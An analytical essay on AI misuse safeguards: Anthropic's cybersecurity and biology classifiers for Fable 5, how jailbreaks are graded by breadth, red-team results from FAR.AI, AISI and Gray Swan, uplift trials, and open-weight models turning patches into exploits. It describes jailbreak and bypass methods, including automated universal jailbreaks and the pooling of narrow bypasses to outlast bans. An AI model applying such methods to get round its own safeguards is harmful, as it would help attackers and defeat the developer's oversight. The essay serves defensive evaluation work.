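Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, thinks some of this blocking cannot work. Anthropic had privately shown her the Amazon report behind the June export controls. In the report, researchers got Fable 5 to identify flaws by making requests that she considers ordinary defensive ones.

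Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* argues that defenders work in a loop of finding a flaw, fixing it, and testing the fix. A useful model has to help with all of this, including explaining why a fix matters and writing a test to confirm that it works. Moussouris concludes that nobody can remove the ability shown in the report without making the model worse at repairing software. Attackers would lose little, because other models, including foreign ones not covered by US export controls, have nearly the same abilities or soon will.

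Moussouris has dealt with an overly broad rule before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its lists. The wording also covered people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating it and eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

This precedent is a good argument against banning a whole area of security work, but it gives less support to the claim that attack and defence are inseparable, because the exemptions depend on someone being able to tell them apart. A regulator can do so by asking a company what it is working on and for whom, which is much harder for an automated filter.

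Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits, even where it allows users to look for flaws. It does this because it accepts that attackers can build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or by studying the patch that fixes the flaw.

Moussouris's argument is strongest for two steps of the routine, finding and fixing flaws. A model can't repair a flaw that it hasn't located, and anyone who compares the repaired code with the original can see what was wrong. A developer that blocked finding but allowed fixing would therefore still reveal many of the flaws it meant to withhold. In its July list, Anthropic tried to avoid this by treating a fix as benign only when the flaw was simple or someone had already identified it. But the new classifier that Anthropic trained to block the behaviour in the Amazon report also flagged more harmless coding and debugging, as one would expect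 from Moussouris's argument. Anthropic's decision in September to open up vulnerability finding also looks like a concession on this point, whatever the reason for it.

The argument is weaker for the later stages of an attack. Patching a flaw doesn't require code that reliably takes over a computer, hides from antivirus software and spreads to other machines. Fable 5.1 still blocks exploit generation and penetration testing, and Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 does too, although cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60%. Multiplying the two reductions suggests that Fable 5.2 intervenes about a sixth as often as Fable 5 did, but this is only a rough estimate because Anthropic measured them across different products. So the company has kept blocking exploits while interfering much less with other work.

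Exploit writing is also a sensible step to block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the unrestricted version, Mythos 5, scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5, whose classifiers passed those tasks to Opus 4.8, performed about as well as that model. An attacker who finds a flaw with Fable 5.1 can still ask another model to write the exploit, but the block makes the attack harder if that model is much worse at writing exploits.

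Safeguards against misuse also hinder defenders. Security professionals write exploits during authorised tests, which Anthropic describes as part of their day-to-day work. The safeguards hinder people outside security work as well. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Anthropic reports scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The two models differ only in their safeguards, which probably explain most of the gap.

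Testing the fix is the hardest step to classify. Moussouris says that after several manual steps, the Amazon researchers ended up with scripts that test patches. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Both may well be describing the same code. A test for a patch often has to trigger the original flaw and check that nothing bad happens. On an unpatched system, the same code shows that the flaw is real, and for some flaws, turning it into an attack may not take much more work.

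Anthropic has not fully resolved this. Its October guidance on vetted access says that people don't need approval to review code or patch known issues, but may need it if the safeguards block work such as validating exploits. So users of the public models can find and fix flaws freely, but still need approval for some of the testing that Moussouris considers part of the same routine.

### What the text of a request cannot show

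Two people might send Fable 5 the same message, asking it to check whether an outsider could get past the login page of a company's website. One works for the company and the other plans to rob it. The right answer depends on whether the website's owner has agreed to the test, which the message does not show.

The sender of a request could say that the owner has agreed, but a thief can say this as easily as an employee. The underlying model isn't a reliable second check either, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

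More context can help with some of this. A classifier trained on many examples may learn that a request is more suspicious when the conversation has already covered how to avoid detection. SC Media reports that Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers on forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated. Monitoring can also cover more than a single request. Zhang and colleagues say that having the model assess its own conversations has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But a longer conversation is still only text from the same person, so while it may show that someone is lying, it can't prove that a system's owner has given permission.

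A developer can classify a request from its text alone when the user openly states a malicious purpose, which Anthropic prohibits even for vetted users. This catches careless attackers, but for everyone else who asks for high-risk help, Anthropic needs evidence from outside the conversation. Before it gives an in-house team access for offensive testing, for example, it asks for confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Without such evidence, a developer has to treat authorised and unauthorised users alike, and Anthropic has chosen to block both from high-risk dual use on Fable.

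### How the biology safeguards differ

Anthropic was stricter with biology than with cybersecurity when it launched Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology queries, including ordinary health questions, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The cybersecurity classifiers were never supposed to block debugging or routine patching, although they sometimes did.

In August, the company revised the written rules used to train the biology classifier, to reduce those blocks. It described harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic says the classifier became better at recognising harmless questions, so the company could reduce the safety margin without deciding to permit dual-use research.

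The main difference is where Anthropic draws the line for the public. In biology, Fable 5 began answering questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and giving clinicians more help, but professional research and drug development remained off limits. In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 began allowing vulnerability finding, which is a central part of professional work.

Moussouris's argument has an equivalent in biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so a rule against growing dangerous pathogens would also block the vaccine. Anthropic accepts that loss on its public model because the possible harm is so much greater, and it sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which is less capable in the field. Pogorelec reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40% with Fable 5.2 in November, but the model still blocked most biology research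 tasks.

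## How many tasks one jailbreak unlocks

Some jailbreaks work on a single blocked request and fail on anything similar, while others work on almost every request in a field. Developers worry most about the broad ones.

### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into three types. A *minor jailbreak* unlocks only behaviour inside the safety margin, which is probably harmless. A *narrow harmful jailbreak* unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A *universal jailbreak* unlocks a wide range of the behaviours that the safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. It usually rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, "because the narrowness limits the attacker".

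As before, D is the set of tasks the safeguards are meant to block. A minor jailbreak unlocks nothing in D, a narrow harmful one unlocks one task or a few closely related ones, and a universal one unlocks most of D. If D has 40 tasks, a technique that unlocks one of them is narrow and a technique that unlocks 35 is universal, but a technique that unlocks 12 is neither. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic handled such cases better by treating breadth as a spectrum, on which a broader technique gives an attacker more help.

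Researchers have not agreed on what share of tasks a jailbreak must unlock to count as "universal". In its 2025 report, Anthropic was most concerned about techniques that extract detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, sets the threshold at 75%. A technique that unlocked 60% of the tasks would be universal by Anthropic's definition but not by FAR.AI's.

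The line between minor and narrow harmful jailbreaks depends on which tasks the developer considers dangerous, so the developer can move it. When Anthropic began allowing the model to find vulnerabilities in source code in September, tricks for getting it to do so stopped counting as jailbreaks. Anthropic's minor category can also include jailbreaks that unlock some "ambiguously harmful" behaviour, which makes it looser than the definition above. A company that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to prefer the mildest label, and Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. That may well have been correct, but outsiders would need to see the unlocked tasks to check.

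### Breadth across tasks, fields and models

A jailbreak can be "broad" because it works on many tasks within a field, in many fields, or on many companies' models. A jailbreak can be broad in one of these ways and narrow in the others.

Fields differ because developers defend some much harder than others. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, described a model that testers at the UK's AISI took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report on FAR.AI's tests, found a similar pattern in two versions of Grok. Ten of their expert-built attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the number of attacks that worked was about the same or higher on Grok 4.5.

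FAR.AI blurred this distinction in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), where it wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in *at least one* field. Most jailbreaks FAR.AI found by random search worked in a single field, although those built by an expert more often worked in three or more.

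The standard example of jailbreaks that work across models is the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), an advisory from an organisation that publishes reports of software flaws. One jailbreak worked on eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the other on seven, with almost the same wording each time. Attackers could use them to get instructions on drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malware. The center described both as "of low severity on their own" but warned that the risk was higher because they worked on so many systems. DeepSeek, one of the companies listed, replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and that the internal details its model had seemed to leak were hallucinations.

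The center gave no reason for the low rating. One plausible reason is that the models of early 2025 could add little to what a determined person could already find, which would make the ceiling, D \ A, low for each of them. A technique that jailbreaks eight weak models may still be less dangerous than one that jailbreaks a single strong model.

When a jailbreak works on many models, it is also easy to underestimate what an attacker gains. If each of the eight companies compares its own jailbroken model with the other seven, each will conclude that the jailbreak of its model adds nothing, because the same prompt gets the same help elsewhere. To avoid this, someone has to compare what attackers could do before the technique existed with what they can do afterwards on any of the eight models.

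Jailbreak techniques can also carry over between versions of a model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past that model's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every field the researchers tested.

### Measuring the share of tasks unlocked

To measure breadth across tasks, a tester first fixes a list S of blocked tasks in one field, before knowing which of them the technique can unlock. The tester then checks that the model refuses these tasks when asked plainly, and applies the same technique to each. The estimated breadth is the number of tasks unlocked (those in both J and S) divided by the number in S. Finally, the tester repeats the measurement on new tasks that were not used to develop or choose the technique.

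A short list gives a very rough estimate. Suppose a technique works on 1 of 20 tasks that the tester drew at random from D. The best estimate of its breadth is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to about 25%. The upper end is the largest true share that would still produce such a poor result reasonably often. If the technique really unlocked 25% of D, the chance of no more than one success in 20 would be

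0.75²⁰ + 20 × 0.25 × 0.75¹⁹ ≈ 2.4%

A technique that looks narrow because it unlocks only 1 of 20 test tasks could still unlock a quarter of everything the developer wants to block. A larger share would make that test result even less likely. If the tester gets 5 successes from 100 tasks, the best estimate is still 5%, but the confidence interval narrows to roughly 2–11%.

These intervals assume that the tasks were sampled at random, but most reported jailbreaks weren't tested that way. People report the tasks on which a technique worked, and often they leave out the failures or never tried other tasks. Five successes could come from five attempts or five hundred, so you can learn almost nothing from a list of successes alone about how widely a technique works.

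New tasks matter because testers often try many techniques and keep the best, and some of the best will only have been lucky. FAR.AI's method shows how to deal with this. Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. They combined 67 known building blocks into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of them at random and 500 on the advice of an experienced tester. For each model and field, an attack had to pass three rounds:

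1. It had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 tasks.
2. It then had to succeed on at least 12 of 24 new tasks.
3. It counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of all 72 tasks in the field.

Imagine that all 1,500 attacks were mediocre and each really unlocked 20% of a field. Each would have about a 5.6% chance of passing the first round, so around 84 would pass by luck. In the second round, an attack this weak would have only about a 0.1% chance, so probably none of the 84 would survive. If FAR.AI had stopped after eight tasks, it could have reported dozens of promising jailbreaks that were nothing of the kind. (The final 72 tasks include the 32 from the first two rounds, which makes the surviving attacks look slightly better than they are.)

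Testers also have to decide what counts as *one* technique. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, wants them to decide this before testing, by putting each attack in exactly one category according to how it manipulates the model. Otherwise, a developer that counts every change of wording as a new technique will find that nearly all jailbreaks are narrow, while a researcher who groups together everything that relies on role-play can call almost any of them universal.

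FAR.AI counted an attack as successful if its automated graders rated the answer relevant, actionable and reasonably complete. People checked 600 of the answers and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so FAR.AI's totals are probably too low. But neither the graders nor the people checked whether the instructions were correct, so an attack could count as unlocking a task even if the answer would fail in practice.

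### What testers have found

A public challenge that Anthropic ran in 2025 provides the best early evidence that jailbreaking a model for many tasks is much harder than for one. Participants tried to get past classifiers that guarded against chemical weapons questions, and a grader told them how complete their answers were. Anthropic reported that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight. Each of those four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and they averaged 50.

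Even the four winners didn't have a technique they could simply reuse. After seven successes, each still needed at least three hours of active work for the last question. Their answers were also less detailed than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions, partly because they moved on once they had a passing score. The classifiers were earlier versions of the ones Anthropic put into its products, so the figures don't measure how secure any current model is.

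By July 2026, the difference between developers was enormous. FAR.AI used the same 1,500 attacks to compare four leading models:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

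More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one field. The cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is a statistical lower bound, because FAR.AI found nothing whose cost it could estimate. The two weaker models did not meet FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards, which requires only defences that other developers already use.

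Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks is only somewhat reassuring, because the 95% interval for the true success rate still extends to about 0.37%. FAR.AI's building blocks can make more than 100 million combinations, so up to a few hundred thousand of them might work. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because they were too expensive to run at this scale. It considers these attacks especially effective against the best-defended models, and a determined attacker with one goal may be willing to pay for them.

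AISI, however, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's system card for the model. The jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model seemed to lose none of its skill. OpenAI fixed the attacks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI's result doesn't contradict AISI's, because FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol after those fixes and used ready-made attacks. Together, the results suggest that the safeguards stop ready-made attacks much better than they stop skilled people who keep adjusting their methods.

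OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, did no better. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step ones. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

An outsider would probably need longer than AISI's testers. For tests in 2025, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some defences so they could examine others separately. If AISI had similar access in 2026, the time its testers took is an estimate of how long a very well-informed attacker would need.

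Those hours have been rising where companies have invested. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, and that a model's general capability had little to do with how well it resisted. AISI found that one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another, but only for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended fields. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports the same 40-fold figure for finding "a general way of getting round a model’s safety rules", which makes the gain sound as if it applied to every field.

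Numbers from late 2026 are available for many more models, but they measure something else. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports break rates, the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In a public contest from November 16 to 27, these ranged across 24 models from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In separate tests on weapons, Gray Swan found these rates for three new models:

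| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking chemical weapons help would have an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra at least once in about 50 attempts, or Gemini 4 Neon in about 12. But a break rate doesn't show how broad any technique is. A rate of 2% could mean that one attacker in 50 has a universal jailbreak that always works, or that every attacker has narrow tricks that occasionally work. The first case is far more dangerous. To tell the two apart, developers would need to test each successful technique on other tasks.

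### Does narrowness limit an attacker?

Anthropic's claim that it does has simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose that an attack has five steps, that the safeguards block all of them, and that each step needs its own bypass with a 30% chance of working. If the attacker has one try at each step, the chance that all five work is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

If a single technique covers every step and has the same 30% chance of working, the attacker has a 30% chance of completing the attack, more than 120 times as high. OpenAI uses the same reasoning in its GPT-5.6 system card, which notes that errors compound across the steps of a biological experiment, so one unreliable step can hold back a whole project.

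The example assumes the attacker needs the model's help with all five steps. An expert who can already do four of them needs only one narrow bypass and has a 30% chance of success. Narrowness therefore limits novices much more than experts, and long projects much more than short ones.

Attackers can also retry. If the attacker can tell when a step has worked and each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, five narrow bypasses take about 17 attempts on average and the single technique takes about three. The narrow route is then only five times as much work, which a patient attacker would accept. The remaining protection depends on whether the developer notices the failures. In the next table, each failed attempt carries some chance of a permanent ban.

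| Chance of a ban after each failure | Attack succeeds with five narrow bypasses | Attack succeeds with one technique for all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (one try only) | 0.2% | 30% |
| 50% | 2% | 46% |
| 20% | 15% | 68% |
| 5% | 58% | 90% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Narrowness is a serious obstacle when monitoring is strict, but it mostly slows the attacker down when monitoring is weak or a banned attacker can open another account. The table would overstate the attacker's chances if 30% were instead the chance that a workable bypass exists at all. In that case, repeating a failed technique would not help, and the attacker would have to look for a different one.

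An attacker can also collect narrow bypasses that other people have found. Suppose D has 40 tasks and each bypass unlocks two of them at random, so a developer that graded the bypasses one at a time would call each one narrow. Twenty bypasses would unlock about 26 tasks, or 64%, and the chance that they covered all five steps of a given attack would be about 10%. With 60 bypasses, that chance would be nearly 80%.

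Real collections probably cover less than this, because bypasses tend to exploit the same weak spots. In the two models that FAR.AI broke, the expert's attacks worked best in almost exactly the same fields as random attacks. FAR.AI concluded that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively, not finding new ones. Developers also fix bypasses once they learn of them, so a collection loses value over time, but an attacker who keeps new bypasses secret avoids much of that loss.

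The strongest objection to Anthropic's claim is that a quick way of producing narrow bypasses is itself a general technique. If someone can make a new one for any task in ten minutes, it hardly matters that each works only once. The four winners of Anthropic's 2025 challenge were partly in this position, because they reused a strategy from one question to the next but still had to adapt it. The last question took them three hours or more, and at that pace a weapons project that needs dozens of answers would have taken weeks of such work. Automation could remove that delay. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

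This is a reason to measure breadth by both the share of tasks one prompt unlocks and the effort needed to unlock the next task. Anthropic's draft severity scale counts the distinct tasks for which the same technique works, so its breadth score could miss a fast method that produces a different prompt each time. A developer that receives a narrow jailbreak should ask how the finder made it and have someone try to make another for an unrelated task. If that takes an afternoon, the developer should treat the method as broad, even though each prompt is narrow.

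## What an attacker gains beyond existing tools

A jailbreak's danger depends on both its breadth and its capability gain, or uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbroken model than without it. The gain depends on the baseline, meaning the tools, models and information the attacker already has.

The set A treated each task as either possible or impossible without the jailbreak, but most real gains are a matter of degree. Suppose an attacker with a fixed amount of time and money has a probability p₀ of completing a task with the baseline tools, and p₁ with the jailbroken model as well. Then

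gain = p₁ − p₀

The ratio p₁ / p₀ can give a very different impression from the difference p₁ − p₀. Going from 1% to 3% triples the chance of success but adds only two percentage points, while going from 60% to 80% adds 20 points but raises the chance by only a third. An attacker can also gain by saving effort. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic's draft severity scale takes account of large savings in skill, time or resources, as well as abilities that are not yet widely available.

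### What belongs in the baseline

For cybersecurity, Anthropic suggests counting scanners, fuzzers, public exploit frameworks and similar public resources as existing tools. A scanner checks systems for known flaws, and a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. Search engines and other AI models also count. But open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, differ from closed models, which a company offers only through its own service.

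| Part of the baseline | What it gives an attacker | Can its maker withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and published research | Explanations and reports of known flaws | Hardly ever |
| Scanners, fuzzers and exploit frameworks | Automated searches and ready-made attack code | Not once people have copies |
| Closed AI models | Whatever their safeguards let through | Yes |
| Open-weight AI models | Nearly everything the model can do | No |

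AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the last row. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use the model or ban them, and anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Some comparisons are misleading because they count everything existing models are capable of, including what attackers can't get them to do. For example, Anthropic found that its weaker public models could also turn security patches into exploits when it switched off their safeguards. Attackers can't switch the safeguards off, so this finding doesn't add those exploits to the baseline of what they can already do.

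### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show that the same output can be severe at one time and harmless at another.

In the 2021 version of the example, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model and uses it to find Log4Shell when no other tool can. Anthropic rates that as severe because the attacker would have a way into a vast number of systems that nobody knew to defend. In the present-day version, a jailbroken model finds the same flaw, but the attacker gains nothing because the flaw is well known and every scanner now detects it.

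A severity rating therefore needs a date, because it can become outdated. It also matters whether the rating applies to an output or to the technique that produced it. A researcher might demonstrate a jailbreak on an old flaw because that is safe and easy to check. The output would give an attacker nothing new, but the same technique might also get the model to find unknown flaws. To test for this, researchers need flaws that the model has not seen. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes an Anthropic study that used only bugs disclosed after the models' knowledge cutoff dates.

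### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure gain is to give some people the AI model, give others only the baseline tools, and compare how they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

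For eight weeks, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what novices could gain from the models themselves. This is closer to the ceiling, D \ A, than to the effect of any one jailbreak.

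| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the cell-growing result came close. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

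AI may have helped novices even though the trial didn't establish that it did. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people finished than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The upper end of the pooled estimate is more useful. It suggests that these models probably made novices at most about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. That limit applies to mid-2025 models used by novices with four hours of training on them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case.

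The gain in the trial may have been small partly because the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes a small preliminary trial that, unlike Hong and colleagues' study, tested a jailbreak. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but none in biology, up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model with no safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists then graded the plans.

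The people with the unguarded model did significantly better than everyone else, while those with the jailbroken model did about as well as those with only the internet. Comparing all three groups let Anthropic separate how much the unguarded model could add to the internet from how much of that extra help the jailbreak provided. This jailbreak seems to have provided little of it.

With eight people in each group, the trial could detect only large differences, so the jailbreak may still have helped a little. Technical problems also disrupted the jailbreak group at the start, and Anthropic gave that group an extra day to compensate. Anthropic cautions against assuming the result holds for other jailbreaks.

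Unguarded AI helped novices write a plan in Anthropic's trial but did little to help them finish the work in the later trial. The two trials used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Hong and colleagues' warning that written tests may overstate how much AI helps in a laboratory.

### Copying the output with weaker models

Trials like these take far too long when someone has just reported a jailbreak. A quicker check is to ask weaker, freely available models for the same output. If they produce it without a bypass, it was already in A. Anthropic used this kind of retesting in June to argue that the Amazon findings added nothing.

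Testing weaker models on flaws that are already known can make them look more capable than they are. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a known flaw is easier because the tester knows where to point the model, while an attacker starting from scratch has to search the whole program.

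The weaker model also has to be about as reliable. Suppose both models find the same flaw, but the stronger one lists 2 suspicious places in the code and the weaker one lists 200. If each place takes an expert 3 hours to check, the stronger model's list takes 6 hours and the weaker one's takes 600. Anthropic's draft scale lowers the gain when an expert has to sort good outputs from bad. To be consistent, a tester should apply the same reduction to the weaker model.

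Epoch AI found it unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws on a fixed budget, since companies also began spending far more on the search. Its main advantage may have been that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. A tester who asked only whether an older model could find the same flaws would miss most of the advantage Epoch AI describes. But in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than those tools.

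Finally, if a weaker model can reproduce one jailbroken output, that is little evidence that it can reproduce the others. If a technique unlocks 30 tasks and weaker models can do the three that a researcher happened to demonstrate, the other 27 still need checking.

### Whether a bypass makes the answers worse

A jailbroken model may answer a question, but badly. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much quality is lost. This is hard to measure on harmful requests because only experts can judge the answers, and outsiders rarely have an unguarded version of the model for comparison.

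The researchers got round both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, for example by training them to, and then applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as

tax = (accuracy of the original model − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy of the original model

The researchers measured accuracy only on questions the jailbroken model answered, so that refusals would not count as mistakes. One version of Meta's Llama model normally solved about 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. The worst jailbreak had a tax of 91%, meaning that it removed 91% of that accuracy and left around 8%. Across all the tests, the largest tax was 92%, but some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by almost nothing. How often a jailbreak got past the refusals did not predict how good the answers were, so a high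 success rate is poor evidence that an attacker gains much.

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger models lost less performance when jailbroken. A year later, Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models did lose less. They say this is partly because weaker models often can't understand the most complicated jailbreaks. On average, the loss was larger on questions that needed a lot of reasoning (21.8%) than on questions that mostly needed recall (12.0%). But Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under the strongest attack they tested.

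To find the attacker's gain, we have to compare the jailbroken model with the baseline as well as with its own normal performance. As an invented example, suppose a leading model can do 80 tasks out of 100 and a free open-weight model can do 60 of the same tasks. Using the average losses that Zhu and colleagues measured for their weakest and strongest models:

| Loss from the jailbreak | Tasks the jailbroken model can do | Gain over the open-weight model |
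|---|---|---|
| 33.1% | about 54 | none |
| 7.7% | about 74 | 14 tasks |
| 0% | 80 | 20 tasks |

If the jailbreak causes the largest loss in performance, the attacker would do better to use the open-weight model, but with the smaller loss the attacker keeps most of the gain. In a similar result with real models, Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat a normally working Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on all five of their tests.

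Both teams got these results with harmless questions and have to assume that the same results hold for harmful ones. Most of the jailbreaks in the later study also fail against current classifiers. Zhu and colleagues would rely on a loss of quality only if someone had measured it for the specific model, jailbreak and task.

### How fast the baseline moves

The Frontier Model Forum warns that an advanced cyber capability may soon become commonplace, and a June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI indicates how soon. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

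In the study that Axios described, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. Only selected organisations could use the model at the time. Then in August, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, of the models Z.ai tested on one exploit-building benchmark, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3.

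Mozilla publishes Firefox fixes in its source code before the updated browser reaches users. During this delay, known as a patch gap, an attacker who works out what a fix is for can attack everyone who doesn't have it yet. This used to take scarce expertise. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that in Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 did it on its own for about $1,000 of computing per browser version.

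KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), from the German trade press, describes how the researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever was public by that version's release date. After one opening instruction, it chose which flaws to use and worked without further help. It succeeded against all six versions that were current between September 17 and October 26, building web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker.

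The experiments took place in an offline sandbox, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that the researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. GLM-5.3's score of six out of six doesn't show that it is better than Mythos Preview, which scored eight out of 18, because the tasks differed. GLM-5.3 could pick the most promising fix in each version and only had to read files, while Mythos Preview had to work with specific patches and get its own code to run.

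Estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models are fairly similar. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from 6 to 7 months before. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's September analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived after five months. If Barry counts back from GLM-5.3's release in August, GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of early 2026, and Anthropic's comparison somewhat overrates it.

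These lags give a rough idea of how long an attacker's gain lasts. If open-weight models trail by *L* months and someone jailbreaks a closed model *t* months after its release, attackers will have another source of the same help in about *L* − *t* months. With AISI's range, a jailbreak found three months after release would give attackers an advantage for about one to four months.

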